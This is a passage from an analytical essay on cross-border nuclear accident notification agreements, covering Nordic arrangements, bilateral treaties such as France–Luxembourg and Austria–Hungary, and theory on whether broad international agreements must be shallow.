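The manual lists several thresholds for sending a message. One, which follows the narrower Finnish wording, is an abnormal safety-related event that could have effects off the site. Another comes from ECURIE's 2017 instructions, which require an alert when urgent measures such as evacuation or sheltering "are being considered or implemented". In practice, therefore, ECURIE can start earlier than the 1987 Decision requires.

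The last threshold is much lower. An authority notifies the others whenever it has information it thinks would be of urgent interest to them. Examples include threats against a plant, minor incidents that attract journalists, traces of fresh fallout, and even rumours that an authority has checked and found baseless. In doubtful cases, the manual advises that "it is better to notify one time too often than the other way around".

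That advice would be risky in a large system, but it does little harm among five countries whose experts know each other. An officer in Helsinki can deal with a Norwegian report about a false rumour in a minute, and the report will help if a newspaper calls about it.

The authorities also tell one another which protective measures they recommend, which they have decided against, and the assessments behind these decisions, so that each can explain to its own public why a neighbour chose differently. If an authority sends nothing, the others should assume that it has no new information or recommendations about protecting its citizens and trade in a possible danger area. This rule avoids many "nothing to report" messages during a long emergency. But a broken connection also produces silence, so the rule's reliability depends on how well the equipment is tested.

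The manual is an arrangement between authorities, and much of it consists of recommendations. No court enforces it, and most of what it covers does not need one. A regulator that repeatedly failed to inform its neighbours would have to explain itself to the working group, which usually meets twice a year.

### The same advice on both sides of a border

The 1987 Decision and the later Euratom directive let neighbouring countries give their people different advice. In 2014 the Nordic authorities went further and published joint guidelines on protective measures, which they call the Flag Book.

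According to Nuclear Engineering International, the guidelines recommend sheltering indoors when the radiation outside reaches 100 microsieverts an hour, and spending less time outdoors, especially for children, from 10 microsieverts an hour. They set separate levels for radioactive substances in the air. A person who stood outside for two days at the higher rate would receive 4.8 millisieverts, almost as much as the 1980 Euratom directive allowed a member of the public in a year.

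Under the guidelines, people should generally shelter for no more than two days, because staying indoors longer quickly causes other kinds of harm. If radiation is still too high after that, the authorities should evacuate them. The guidelines, which the authorities developed from Finnish ones, also cover later clean-up of homes and handling of radioactive waste.

Countries with the same thresholds will give the same advice only if they agree on the radiation level. They may disagree, especially before the plume arrives, when they depend on forecasts. Denmark, Norway and Sweden use a Danish computer system called ARGOS to predict the consequences of a release, while Finland uses a European one called RODOS. The Nordic authorities accept that different models and inputs can give different risk areas, and if there is time, they compare results before deciding. The Nordic weather services have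 a system that lets each country see the others' forecasts of how a release will spread.

### Did the agreements make the Nordic countries open?

The usual explanation for this cooperation is that the Nordic countries are alike and have worked together for a long time. Andersson, Linde and colleagues, in *Joint Nordic nuclear research to strengthen nuclear emergency preparedness*, point to a shared cultural heritage and to cooperation on nuclear safety since the 1950s. Since 1977 the countries have funded a joint research programme, now called NKS, which contributes about a million euros a year to projects. Each of its emergency preparedness activities involves at least three Nordic countries, so experts who may have to call each other in an emergency have often worked together before.

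The dates broadly support this account, though its writers include the programme's chairman and would be expected to think well of the programme. A Nordic contact body for atomic energy dates from 1957 and a Nordic society for radiation protection from 1964, both well before the notification agreements. The regulators' joint working group on emergencies followed only in 1993, and the manual and the Flag Book came later still. Long contact probably helped governments reach the agreements, which then gave the regulators more to do together.

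Each country also had something to gain. Sweden and Finland both run reactors on the Baltic coast, so each needs warnings from the other. Denmark has never had a nuclear power plant, so it had much less to offer Sweden in return for warnings. Sweden may have accepted the unequal exchange because secrecy about Barsebäck would have strengthened the Danish case for closing it.

Most of the evidence suggests that the agreements recorded an openness that already existed. The preamble to the Barsebäck agreement refers to informal cooperation on safety and emergency planning since 1970. Sweden promised documents that its regulators already held. Swedish law has long given anyone the right to read official documents that are not secret, so Denmark could probably have obtained many of the promised documents by asking.

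The events of 28 April 1986 also suggest that habit matters more than legal duty among these regulators. According to a timeline from Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, at 15:00 that day all the other Nordic nuclear power plants received a request to take measurements, after Sweden's Forsmark plant had detected radiation. None of the general notification agreements existed yet. The manual's lowest threshold suggests the same, since the authorities adopted it although no treaty required it.

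Informal contact had not been enough for Denmark. Denmark and Sweden set up joint committees on Barsebäck in 1979 and 1982, and their 1985 agreement followed the second committee's recommendations. The agreement replaced favours between officials with regular deliveries of information, which would continue after those officials retired. The notification agreements set a similarly clear rule for emergencies, so a duty officer could alert the other country without first asking a minister whether to disclose something embarrassing.

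The agreements therefore probably made Nordic openness more dependable without creating it. Governments that already trust each other are the most likely to sign such agreements, so the Nordic record is weak evidence that the same terms would change how a secretive government behaves. Better evidence would be a record of when each neighbour heard about a real event at a Nordic plant, like Slovenia's timeline for Krško.

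## Agreements between other neighbouring states

Many other neighbouring states have signed bilateral agreements, although few have worked together on nuclear safety for as long as the Nordic countries and some have been adversaries. The IAEA's 1990 collection contains the texts of dozens of these agreements. Member states chose which texts to submit, so it may omit some.

In the index, fourteen pairs of countries have an agreement whose title mentions early or prompt notification. The countries signed them all between 1986 and 1989. Five of the pairs are Nordic. Four others include the Soviet Union, which signed with Finland and Denmark in 1987 and with Sweden and Austria in 1988. The rest are Argentina with Brazil, Sweden with East Germany, and the United Kingdom with Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands.

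Several older agreements also require warnings, though their titles don't indicate it. France signed such agreements with Switzerland in 1979, West Germany in 1981 and Luxembourg in 1983. Much of the rest of the collection has little to do with emergencies. For instance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had arrangements to exchange technical information with about twenty countries, most of them far from the United States.

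### What the agreements add

Two neighbours that have joined the Early Notification Convention already owe each other a warning about a release that may cross their border, so a further agreement is useful for what it adds to that duty. The table gives one example of each main addition, though many agreements contain several. The texts are in the IAEA's collection, except for the Norwegian–Dutch one, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency summarised in an abstract of the *Memorandum of understanding* (1989).

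| Addition | Example | What the two states undertake |
|---|---|---|
| A lower trigger | Norway and the Netherlands, 1989 | To notify each other at once of any abnormal radiation levels in their countries |
| Plant data before any accident | East and West Germany, 1987 | To describe their reactors to each other, including the cooling circuits and safety systems |
| Regular expert meetings | France and West Germany, 1976 | To hold a joint safety commission at least once a year |
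| Direct lines | France and Switzerland, 1979 | To keep alert centres that can exchange messages day and night |
| Coordinated protective measures | Austria and Hungary, 1987 | To consult at once on aligning their measures if either side thinks it necessary |

The Norwegian–Dutch trigger is about as low as possible. An official who sees an abnormal reading does not have to trace it to a plant or judge whether it will matter to the other country before giving notification. The North Sea separates the two countries, so a reading in one could give the other many hours to prepare.

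Some agreements also cover harmless events that may alarm people. France and West Germany agreed to tell each other about events at their civil nuclear plants that could worry people living near the border, even if no radiological consequences were possible. A fire in a plant's office building or a leak like the one at Krško would probably count. As with the Nordic triggers, the neighbouring government can then answer questions from its own public.

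An annex to the agreement between the two German states lists the plant data they would exchange. For each reactor, the list includes the size and fuel of the core, the control systems, the steam generators, the containment and the permitted discharges. An expert who knows how much radioactive material a core holds and what barriers contain it can estimate the worst possible release before anyone has taken measurements.

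The Franco-German commission grew out of talks that began in 1972, when experts from the two countries started comparing the safety of Fessenheim, a French plant near the border, with that of a similar German plant at Neckarwestheim. Their discussions spread to general questions of reactor safety, and in 1976 the responsible ministers exchanged letters formalising the meetings. The commission's subjects include emergency plans and the choice of sites near the border.

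Under the Franco-Swiss agreement, alerts go between the French prefectures nearest the border and the monitoring centre of the Swiss Meteorological Institute in Zurich. (A prefect represents the French government in a department, one of the country's main administrative districts.) The institute is suited to this role because it has staff at night and can start forecasting the path of a release immediately. The centre that receives an alert can call the sender back to confirm it, which guards against hoaxes and garbled messages. The two countries test the whole line, from the plant to the alert centre across the border, at least once a year.

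France and West Germany gave local authorities an even more direct role in a 1977 agreement on help after disasters. French prefects and the authorities of the German border states can ask each other for help without going through their national governments, and border municipalities can do the same if necessary. Rescue teams may cross the border without passports and, in urgent cases, away from the official crossing points. The agreement covers all kinds of disasters, so officials are likely to use it more often than one that applies only to nuclear accidents.

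### France and Luxembourg: a plant near a friendly border

When France and Luxembourg signed their agreement in 1983, France was building the Cattenom nuclear power plant about ten kilometres from Luxembourg. A wind of 18 kilometres an hour would carry a release across the border in just over half an hour.

Under Article 1, each country must inform the other "sans retard" (without delay) of incidents or accidents in civil activities that could have radiological consequences for the other's territory. The article specifically mentions events inside a nuclear power plant. Unlike the convention, it does not require a release to be likely, but the country where the event happens must still judge whether the consequences could reach its neighbour.

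Articles 2 to 7 set up the channel and closely follow the Franco-Swiss text. The French alert centres are again the prefectures of the border departments, and the Luxembourg centre is in the interior ministry. The system must work around the clock, be tested annually, and include a way to confirm each alert by calling back.

Under Articles 8 to 10, the sender must give all the data it has that would help the other side assess the risk. The items named are close to those the convention later listed, but do not include environmental monitoring results. The sender must also provide updates, including a message when the situation is over.

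Article 11 lets each government send one or two representatives to the other country in an emergency, once the alert authorities have agreed. They may bring their own communications equipment and report what they learn to their own authorities. A Luxembourg official in the French prefecture could hear that an evacuation was under discussion well before anyone had drafted a formal message. Neither the convention nor the 1987 Decision has an equivalent provision.

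Article 12 extends the procedure to other emergencies that could have radiological consequences across the border, but exempts military secrets. It would therefore apply to an accident with a nuclear weapon, which the convention leaves to voluntary reporting. Article 13 covers events that might merely worry people in the border region.

Under the final article of Luxembourg's agreement, neither country can withdraw until the last nuclear power plant in the border region has stopped operating. By contrast, Switzerland and West Germany can each leave their agreements with France on six months' notice, and Denmark and Sweden could leave theirs on Barsebäck with the same notice.

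In September 1988 the two governments also exchanged letters extending a 1962 agreement between their fire services. Each agreed to provide what help it could after a nuclear accident in either country. This includes taking in people who have fled or may have to flee. The host country decides where to accommodate them and cannot claim the cost from the other. Luxembourg is about 80 kilometres from north to south, so a large evacuation there would almost certainly send people abroad.

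The agreement does not provide for regular meetings or sharing plant data, and it does not require the two countries to take the same protective measures. For two friendly states near the same plant, a fast and well-tested communication line may matter more than any of these.

### Austria: a state without nuclear power

Austria has no operating nuclear power plant. Austrians voted in 1978 against starting up the only one their country had built. Several neighbouring countries run reactors, so Austria needs warnings from them but has few of its own to give.

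Austria's agreement with Hungary, signed in Vienna on 29 April 1987, is one of the most complete in the IAEA's collection. It obliges the two governments to notify each other directly of an emergency and to provide the same eight kinds of information as the convention requires. An event counts as an emergency only if radioactive material has escaped or is very likely to escape, and if danger to people in the neighbouring country cannot be ruled out "mit Sicherheit" (with certainty).

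The convention requires a government to notify if a release could matter to another state, whereas the second condition in the Austrian–Hungarian wording lets it stay silent only if it is sure that nobody across the border is at risk. Officials can rarely be sure of that in the first hours of an accident, so most doubtful cases should lead to notification. The emergency can also have started in a third country, so Hungary might owe Austria a warning about an accident in Ukraine.

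Article 6 extends the exchange of information to events that are not emergencies but could worry people in either country. Under Article 7, if either government thinks an emergency requires it, the heads of the two delegations to a joint commission must arrange immediate talks to align protective measures as far as necessary, though the talks may not end in agreement.

Most of the other articles apply in ordinary times:

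- The joint commission meets at least every two years.
- The two governments regularly exchange information on their nuclear programmes, safety laws and radiation readings.
- A country that plans a nuclear power plant, or certain other nuclear facilities, must describe its main technical features at least two years before it is due to start. The same information is due for plants that were already running when the agreement took effect.
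- The other country may comment, and the authorities responsible for the plant must receive those comments for consideration.
- They test the notification system at least once a year.

Austria has much the same rights under its agreement with Hungary as Denmark has under the Nordic guidelines of 1976. It can ask questions about a plant and object to it, but cannot stop it. In return, Austria must supply data about its own territory if Hungary needs them to assess a plant's effects. Hungary gave more than it got, perhaps because it preferred answering questions regularly to facing regular protests.

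Austria had already signed an agreement with Czechoslovakia in November 1982, more than three years before Chernobyl. Its threshold for notification is even lower, because a release does not have to be likely. A country must warn the other of any unforeseen event at a nuclear plant if the authorities cannot rule out danger to people near the border on the other side. The warning must go out no later than when the country starts measures to protect its own people near the border.

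This text combines two approaches that the convention and the 1987 Decision later used separately. The duty to notify starts with the event, and a visible government decision serves as the deadline. A government that has misjudged an event, or hopes to keep it quiet, therefore has no excuse for not notifying its neighbour once it begins an evacuation. This design is better than either of the later rules alone, although it covers only people near the border.

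Czechoslovakia also agreed to measure radioactivity in air, water, soil and crops around its plants near the border, at points between each plant and Austria. It had to send the results at least once a year, and immediately if they changed significantly. But Austria could share the information it received only with the offices that needed it to protect the public, whereas Denmark could publish what Sweden sent about Barsebäck. This restriction may have made the agreement easier for a communist government to accept.

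By May 2024, Austria had bilateral agreements with ten countries, according to its entry in *Emergency Preparedness and Response Country Fact Sheets*. They were Belarus, the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Russia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Switzerland and Ukraine. Six of these are neighbours of Austria. Its other two neighbours, Italy and Liechtenstein, have no working nuclear power plants. The list is long partly because five of the partners were once parts of Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union, which Austria used to deal with as single states.

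### Finland and the Soviet Union: a political divide

Finland and the Soviet Union signed their agreement in Helsinki on 7 January 1987, seven weeks before Finland signed with Sweden and Norway. The two countries were officially on friendly terms, and the preamble cites their 1948 treaty of friendship. But Finland was a small democracy bordering a one-party superpower that had at first kept silent about Chernobyl.

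Article 4 copies the convention's trigger for notification almost word for word and requires the same information. Its main advantage is that the notice must go directly to the other party. Finland's radiation and nuclear safety authority handles these notices, and the State Committee on the Use of Atomic Energy handled them in the Soviet Union. Specialists could therefore alert each other without waiting for two foreign ministries.

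Under Article 5, the parties "are ready to" notify each other of other nuclear accidents that could have effects across the border. This would include military accidents, but the wording only expresses willingness, and the state that had the accident judges whether the effects could cross the border. Article 6 is firmer and requires immediate notice of any abnormally high radiation within 300 kilometres of the border that could matter to the other country, even if it comes from somewhere else.

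Under Article 2, each country gives the other information about how its plants operate and whatever else would help to assess an accident or plan protective measures. This applies only to plants within 300 kilometres of the border or of the other country's territorial waters in the Gulf of Finland. The Leningrad plant, on the southern shore of the gulf, is well within that distance. Chernobyl is about 1,000 kilometres from Finland, so Finland would have had a right to a warning about an accident there, but not to any information about the reactor beforehand.

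Under the remaining articles, each country may use the plant data only for the purposes of Article 2 unless the authorities agree otherwise. The duty to provide information is subject to each country's law, and the parties settle disputes only by negotiation. Either party can withdraw with a year's notice.

This agreement contains less than Austria's agreement with Hungary. It does not lower the trigger for accidents, provide for regular meetings or oblige anyone to coordinate protective measures. The agreement between the two Germanys suggests that politically divided states can agree on more than this. It also uses the convention's accident trigger, but East and West Germany promised to consult at least once a year and to describe their reactors in detail. Each could freely use the information it received unless the other had marked it confidential. They agreed to this despite disagreeing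 about much more basic questions, including the status of Berlin. The arrangement lasted only three years, until German unification in 1990, so there was little time to see how well it worked.

There is little public evidence of whether states answered each other's calls when relations were bad, and the texts cannot settle it. The texts do suggest which parts would hold up best. Plant data that a country has already received stay useful after diplomats stop talking, at least until the plant changes. Named technical offices can stay in contact while ministers avoid each other. The exchange of data is the easiest part to let lapse, because Article 2 sets no dates and leaves the practical details to the authorities. A year's notice prevents a sudden withdrawal, but a state can still stop communicating without withdrawing.

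Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested such agreements more severely than anything since the Cold War. They seem to have survived, at least formally. More than two years later, Austria and Bulgaria still listed both Russia and Ukraine as partners in their fact sheets. Austria and Lithuania still listed Belarus, from which Russian troops had attacked Ukraine. Lithuania's nuclear regulator said it was obliged to inform Belarus about nuclear events in Lithuania. Lithuania has good reason to want the same from Belarus, which opened a nuclear power plant about 50 kilometres from Vilnius in 2020.

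An entry on a list shows that a government still counts the agreement as valid, not that messages arrive or that experts still meet. Joining NATO in 2023 did not end Finland's agreement with Russia, which has no expiry date and lapses only a year after one side gives notice. If either side withdrew, Russia would still have to notify Finland under the convention, but Finland would lose the plant data, the warnings about radiation from elsewhere and the guarantee of a direct message.

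These agreements are therefore worth keeping during a crisis mainly because they take little to maintain and don't have to be renegotiated. There is much weaker evidence that they would make a hostile government report an embarrassing accident sooner.

### Why neighbours also need direct contact

The fact sheets come from HERCA, the association of the heads of Europe's radiation protection authorities. In 2014 HERCA and WENRA, an association of nuclear safety regulators, published guidance on coordinating protective measures across borders. They advise neighbouring countries to take the same measures as the accident country in the first hours, when reliable information is scarce, as long as that country's response seems reasonable. Each country can adjust its measures once it knows more.

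The guidance addresses a problem seen after Chernobyl, when West German authorities warned people against eating fresh vegetables while French authorities across the Rhine at first did not.

National rules still make such differences likely. Austria's fact sheet sets the projected dose for keeping children and pregnant women indoors at 1 millisievert, and for other adults at 10. Croatia's sets it at 100 millisieverts over seven days for everyone. The comparison is rough because the Austrian entry gives no period, but the gap is large. If forecasts after an accident at Krško showed 5 millisieverts in both countries, Austrian children would stay indoors while Croatian children could go out. Under the HERCA–WENRA guidance, both governments would start by following Slovenia.

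To copy another country's measures, officials must know about them before they announce their own. The IAEA and ECURIE channels are not enough for this because their messages pass through an intermediary and use standard fields. A neighbour needs more specific information, such as which villages an order covers, when it will be announced, whether roads to the border will stay open and how confident the experts are. A duty officer can get those answers in one telephone call to someone who has a map of the area covered.

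An accident at Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant could leave Romanian officials little time to act. If the plant declares a general emergency, Bulgaria plans to evacuate everyone within 2 kilometres and then everyone within 30 kilometres. According to the fact sheet, 124,000 people live in the larger zone. The reactors are only a few kilometres from the Danube, which forms the border with Romania, so many Romanian villages are also within 30 kilometres. Romanian officials would have to decide what to do about those villages while the Bulgarian evacuation was starting.

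The joint guidance recommends that countries prepare to evacuate people within 5 kilometres of a plant, and to shelter people and distribute iodine tablets within 20 kilometres. It also recommends having a strategy for extending evacuation to 20 kilometres, and sheltering and iodine distribution to 100. Around a plant near a border, these zones make sense only if both countries have planned them together.

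Direct contact between neighbours cannot replace the wider channels. A prefect in eastern France cannot brief Portugal or Japan, and the neighbour he calls has only part of the information. HERCA's guidance is also voluntary, though Lithuania reports that it has written the joint approach into its law.

### Uneven texts, missing pairs and too many calls

Bilateral agreements vary so much that a duty officer could struggle to apply them, and having to check ten texts in an emergency would waste valuable time. Austria's two agreements with communist neighbours had different triggers and secrecy rules. France's nuclear safety arrangement with Italy lets regulators share most information freely, but its model arrangement for seven other countries treats information as confidential by default.

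The simplest remedy is for a state to send all its neighbours the same message whenever an event meets the lowest trigger in any of the agreements. A neighbour is unlikely to object to a warning it was not entitled to. Governments can also reduce the variation by reusing a text, as France did with Switzerland, West Germany and Luxembourg. Some of the variation is sensible, though. Luxembourg, which is beside the Cattenom plant, needs an annual test of the line more than Ireland, whose nearest working nuclear power plant is more than 200 kilometres away.

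Missing agreements between particular pairs of states are harder to excuse. Ireland lists only the United Kingdom as a partner. Cyprus listed only Greece in 2019 and said it had begun a procedure for reaching agreements with other neighbours. The IAEA's collection has no agreement between Norway and the Soviet Union, although they shared a border and Norway had submitted its agreements with several other countries.

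Under the convention, and ECURIE for its members, a state without a bilateral agreement still gets a warning. Many of the missing agreements are also between states where the risk is low, such as Austria and Italy. But governments that distrust each other are among the least likely to sign, which leaves them with only the convention's more limited duties.

A simple calculation illustrates the objection about the number of calls. If ten states each made an agreement with all the others, they would need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2, because each agreement covers two states). With a shared hub, they would need only ten connections, one each. The difference grows quickly with the number of states. The 27 EU members would need 351 agreements, and the 132 states in the convention would need 8,646.

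Every agreement also needs upkeep. If each pair tested its line once a year, ten states would run 45 tests, compared with ten if each state tested only its line to a central hub. A ministry that changed its telephone number would have to tell nine partners instead of one, and any partner that missed the notice might discover that its number was out of date only during an accident.

Suppose one officer has to phone nine offices about an accident, and each call takes four minutes. The calls would take 36 minutes, compared with four minutes for a single call to a hub. In 36 minutes, a wind of 18 kilometres an hour would carry a release about 11 kilometres. If all nine offices called back to confirm, the officer would have another nine calls to answer.

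The hub then takes time to pass the message on. The Commission took 22 minutes to forward the Krško alert. At that speed, all nine states would hear from the hub 26 minutes after the officer first picked up the telephone. With direct calls, the first six neighbours on the officer's list would hear sooner, after 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 minutes, and the last three would hear later than from the hub.

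A combination works better than either method alone. The officer could call the hub first and then the three neighbours closest to the plant, making four calls instead of nine. Those three would hear after 8, 12 and 16 minutes, and the other six after 26. If each of the ten states had three neighbours close enough to need direct warning, the group would need 15 bilateral agreements in addition to the hub.

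These figures are for an officer who has to telephone each state. Sending a written message to every state at once, as the Nordic authorities do, removes most of the delay. All nine governments may then call the same small office with questions. The officer can refer the more distant governments to the hub and keep the line free for the neighbours that have to decide whether to evacuate people.

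## Small groups with deep duties and large groups with thin ones

States can organise their telephone lines well and still disagree about how much each of them should have to report. The Early Notification Convention, which governments agreed after Chernobyl, has fairly thin duties and now has 132 member states. The European Community's twelve members accepted deeper duties under the 1987 Decision. Scholars who study agreements on trade, arms and pollution disagree about whether large agreements have to be thin.

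### Depth and breadth

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define an agreement's depth as how much more it requires of states than they would do without it. They would rather measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty captures, but it is hard to know what an ideal treaty would achieve.

By this definition, a rule can be strict without being deep. A treaty that required governments to tell their own citizens about an evacuation would be strict but not deep, because governments would do that anyway.

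Measuring an agreement's depth requires estimating what governments would have done without it. For a tariff treaty, Downs and colleagues suggest using the tariff at signing or projecting the earlier trend. This is harder for notification because serious accidents are so rare that most governments have no record of how they behave after one.

Breadth, the share of relevant states that an agreement binds, is easier to measure. (Some writers use the word for the range of subjects an agreement covers, as in the New York University report *What Makes International Agreements Work*.) A simple count of members can mislead, because some states matter far more than others. Russia's absence would weaken a nuclear warning system much more than Malta's would.

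### Why deep agreements might need few members

Governments generally keep the treaties they sign, although few treaties provide for punishment. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and several other scholars concluded that punishment is mostly unnecessary. They thought governments usually broke treaties because of vague wording, weak administration, or social and economic changes beyond their control. They also thought consultation, technical help and openness would work better than threats.

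Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt the conclusion drawn from it. Governments choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore only show that governments promised little beyond what they were already prepared to do.

The argument for a trade-off then depends on how the temptation to cheat grows as the agreed cuts get deeper. Downs and colleagues imagine two states with tariffs of 100 percent that agree to cut them equally. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariff again. For a 5 percent cut, two periods of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. The deepest cut the two states can sustain is about 37 percent, and even then only if a single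 breach ends cooperation permanently. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

Governments are also reluctant to punish each other severely. Downs and colleagues think leaders keep penalties moderate because they expect to want an exception themselves, for example when a recession leads an industry to demand protection.

If governments won't impose the penalties that deep duties need, a group can still take on deeper duties by leaving out the states most likely to break the rules. The remaining members can then set and enforce a higher standard. Downs and colleagues suggest this may be why many deep agreements have few members. But they say they do not know whether states must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a large community.

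*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) explains why states might start with a small group and admit others later, in an order that depends on what each wants. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) illustrates the reasoning with eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, that vote on one limit for everyone. If all eleven vote, the sixth state is in the middle and its preferred limit wins. If only the first five form the group, the third state is in the middle and the limit is much stricter. The group can admit the other states as they become willing to accept its limit.

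### Free riding and penalties for outsiders

The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. In 1994 he predicted that environmental agreements would have either many members that promised very little or a few that promised a lot, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. The difficulty is free riding, because a country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it joins the treaty and pays for cuts of its own.

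Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, considers a simple case with ten identical countries. As more of them join a climate agreement, each member has to cut emissions more for the benefit of the rest, so each saves more by leaving. Only groups of two or three are stable. If the ten countries form five pairs, their average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient price.

A large group with a thin duty is sometimes the better choice. Barrett (2002) shows that countries will often do better if they all take part and set the duty at the best level everyone will accept. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, also finds that modest agreements can be worthwhile because they attract more members. The worry is that governments will agree on something worthless. When 195 states adopted the Paris climate agreement, Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, asked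 whether consensus had been possible because the agreement required so little.

Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that stayed out. In his model, fairly low tariffs produce a large and stable membership for carbon prices up to $50 a ton. His club is meant to be large and relies on excluding or penalising outsiders cheaply, whereas the group Downs and colleagues describe relies on choosing its members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

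Nuclear warnings fit this theory only partly. Free riding is easy because the convention requires its parties to warn any state at risk, including those that have not joined. Yet nearly every country with a nuclear power plant has joined. One likely reason is that a country pays for emission cuts every year, while a promise to send warnings costs it little until it has an accident.

Withholding warnings would be a bad way to penalize countries for staying outside the group. It would endanger people who had no say in their government's decision, and it might endanger the members' own citizens too. A group can more reasonably limit its other information to members, such as regular reports of food restrictions and radiation readings. The United Kingdom lost its right to those reports when it left ECURIE.

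The temptation to cheat also varies greatly between duties. Every authority gains from a shared message format, and none gains by using its own. Reporting normal radiation readings takes little effort and embarrasses nobody. Governments are more tempted to hide a serious accident, because they may hope to fix the problem before anyone finds out. Most of the duties ECURIE adds to the convention are of the easier kind, so its members could probably accept those duties without much threat of punishment.

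Governments can also make cheating harder by choosing a duty that others can check. Downs and colleagues give the example of oil tankers. For more than twenty years, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges were at least three times the limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Ports could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance with the new rule was almost perfect. The 1987 Decision's trigger has a similar advantage, because an evacuation is hard to hide.

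### When members can accept different duties

Gilligan objects that the trade-off usually depends on every member having the same duty. Suppose two countries want to clean up a lake and a third does not care much. If all three must accept one pollution limit, the third country will weaken it. If each can have its own limit, the third can join with a smaller cut while the other two keep their strict limits.

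In his five-country example, without a treaty, four countries would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2, while one that leaves out the fifth country reduces it only to about 3.5. The four members also cut less in the smaller treaty, emitting about 1.5 units between them compared with 0.8 in the larger one. The fifth country's cut benefits the other four enough that they will accept deeper cuts of their own to get it.

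This result relies on an assumption that removes most of the free riding. In Gilligan's model, if any invited country refuses the treaty, nothing takes effect and the talks start again, so no country can stay out and enjoy the others' cuts. The fifth country would prefer to be left out of a treaty among the other four. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. Because of it, his reply answers the argument about a single rule much better than it answers Barrett's and Nordhaus's argument about free riding.

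The two sides also differ on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gilligan notes that it took effect with members that accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of these chemicals, and that concerns about a trade-off did not come up. But Downs and colleagues had already called it shallow, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. If they are right, the protocol shows that a large agreement is possible, but not that it can be deep.

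A trade-off between size and depth could also appear as an organisation grows. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, considers whether an organisation promotes less cooperation as it admits more members, even if it began without this problem. The risk is greatest if decisions require consensus, since each new member can block them. Euratom faces less of this risk because the Council adopts radiation safety standards by qualified majority.

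Different nuclear notification duties are mostly easy to combine. Norway and the Netherlands can report every abnormal reading to each other whether or not Argentina does the same. The convention permits further agreements, so willing states can add duties without asking the others to accept them. It also lets a state reject its dispute procedure while keeping the same duty to warn as every other party.

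### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten states are equally likely to have a nuclear accident. Under a thin rule that binds all ten, neighbours receive a useful warning of 30 percent of accidents. Four of the states could instead form a club with a deep rule that catches 90 percent of accidents in its members. Suppose there are ten accidents, one in each state:

- The universal rule alone catches 3.0 accidents (10 × 0.3).
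- The club alone catches 3.6 (4 × 0.9) and misses all six accidents outside it.
- Both together catch 5.4, made up of 3.6 in the club and 1.8 outside it (6 × 0.3).

This assumes that the deep rule catches every accident in the club that the thin rule would have caught.

Now suppose that each outsider is twice as accident-prone as a member. In the same period, the four members have four accidents and the six outsiders have twelve, sixteen in total. The club alone still catches 3.6, but the universal rule now catches 4.8 and both together catch 7.2. The club alone catches fewer accidents than the universal rule once outsiders are more than a third more accident-prone than members.

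This comparison assumes that outsiders follow the universal rule as well as members do. A secretive government might be more likely to have an accident and less likely to report it. The last row of the table keeps the higher risk but assumes that outsiders report only 10 percent of their accidents under the universal rule.

| Assumption | Accidents | Universal rule alone | Club alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
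| All states have the same risk | 10 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Outsiders have twice the risk | 16 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Outsiders have twice the risk and report less | 16 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The choice between a club and a universal rule therefore depends heavily on how states outside the club behave, and governments may know little about that in advance. Having both is best in every row, provided the club does not weaken the universal rule, as it might if members put all their effort into the club and neglected the wider agreement. Even then, having both would beat the universal rule alone in the second row as long as the universal rule caught more than 10 percent of outsiders' accidents.

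The record gives a slight reason to worry that members of a small group will neglect the larger one. Several Community members joined the convention years after they adopted the 1987 Decision. The Community's own system may have made the convention seem less urgent, but slow parliaments and ministries could explain the delay equally well.

Counting accidents also leaves out which states receive the warning. Ten accidents, with nine other states to warn each time, make 90 possible warnings. If all states have the same risk, the universal rule delivers 27 of them (3.0 × 9). The club delivers 10.8 (3.6 × 3), because each member warns only the other three. On this measure, the club alone does much worse even when outsiders are no more dangerous than members. The difference matters less if the club's members are close together and the other states are far away.

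### The Soviet Union in 1986

When Chernobyl exploded, the 1980 Euratom rule had already made the Community a kind of notification club, but the Soviet Union was not a member. Much deeper duties among the same members would not have produced a Soviet warning either. Sweden, Finland and Austria were also outside the Community, so they would have had no right to the club's information.

A club with deeper duties would still have been useful once the radioactive cloud reached its members, because a rule like the 1987 Decision would have required them to share their radiation readings and food restrictions. The example above leaves out this benefit because it counts only accident warnings.

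It is less certain that a thin universal rule would have made the Soviet government speak sooner, because the government might have broken a treaty as readily as it ignored its neighbours. But a duty to warn would at least have given Soviet officials a reason to raise the subject with their superiors and a named office to contact.

The Soviet Union, whose accident had caused the problem, joined the convention before the end of 1986 and so accepted the duty to warn. It probably would not have joined a system under the Community's court, given that Russia still refuses the convention's much weaker procedure for disputes. This is the best support in the nuclear record for accepting thin duties in return for wider membership.

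### What explains ECURIE's depth

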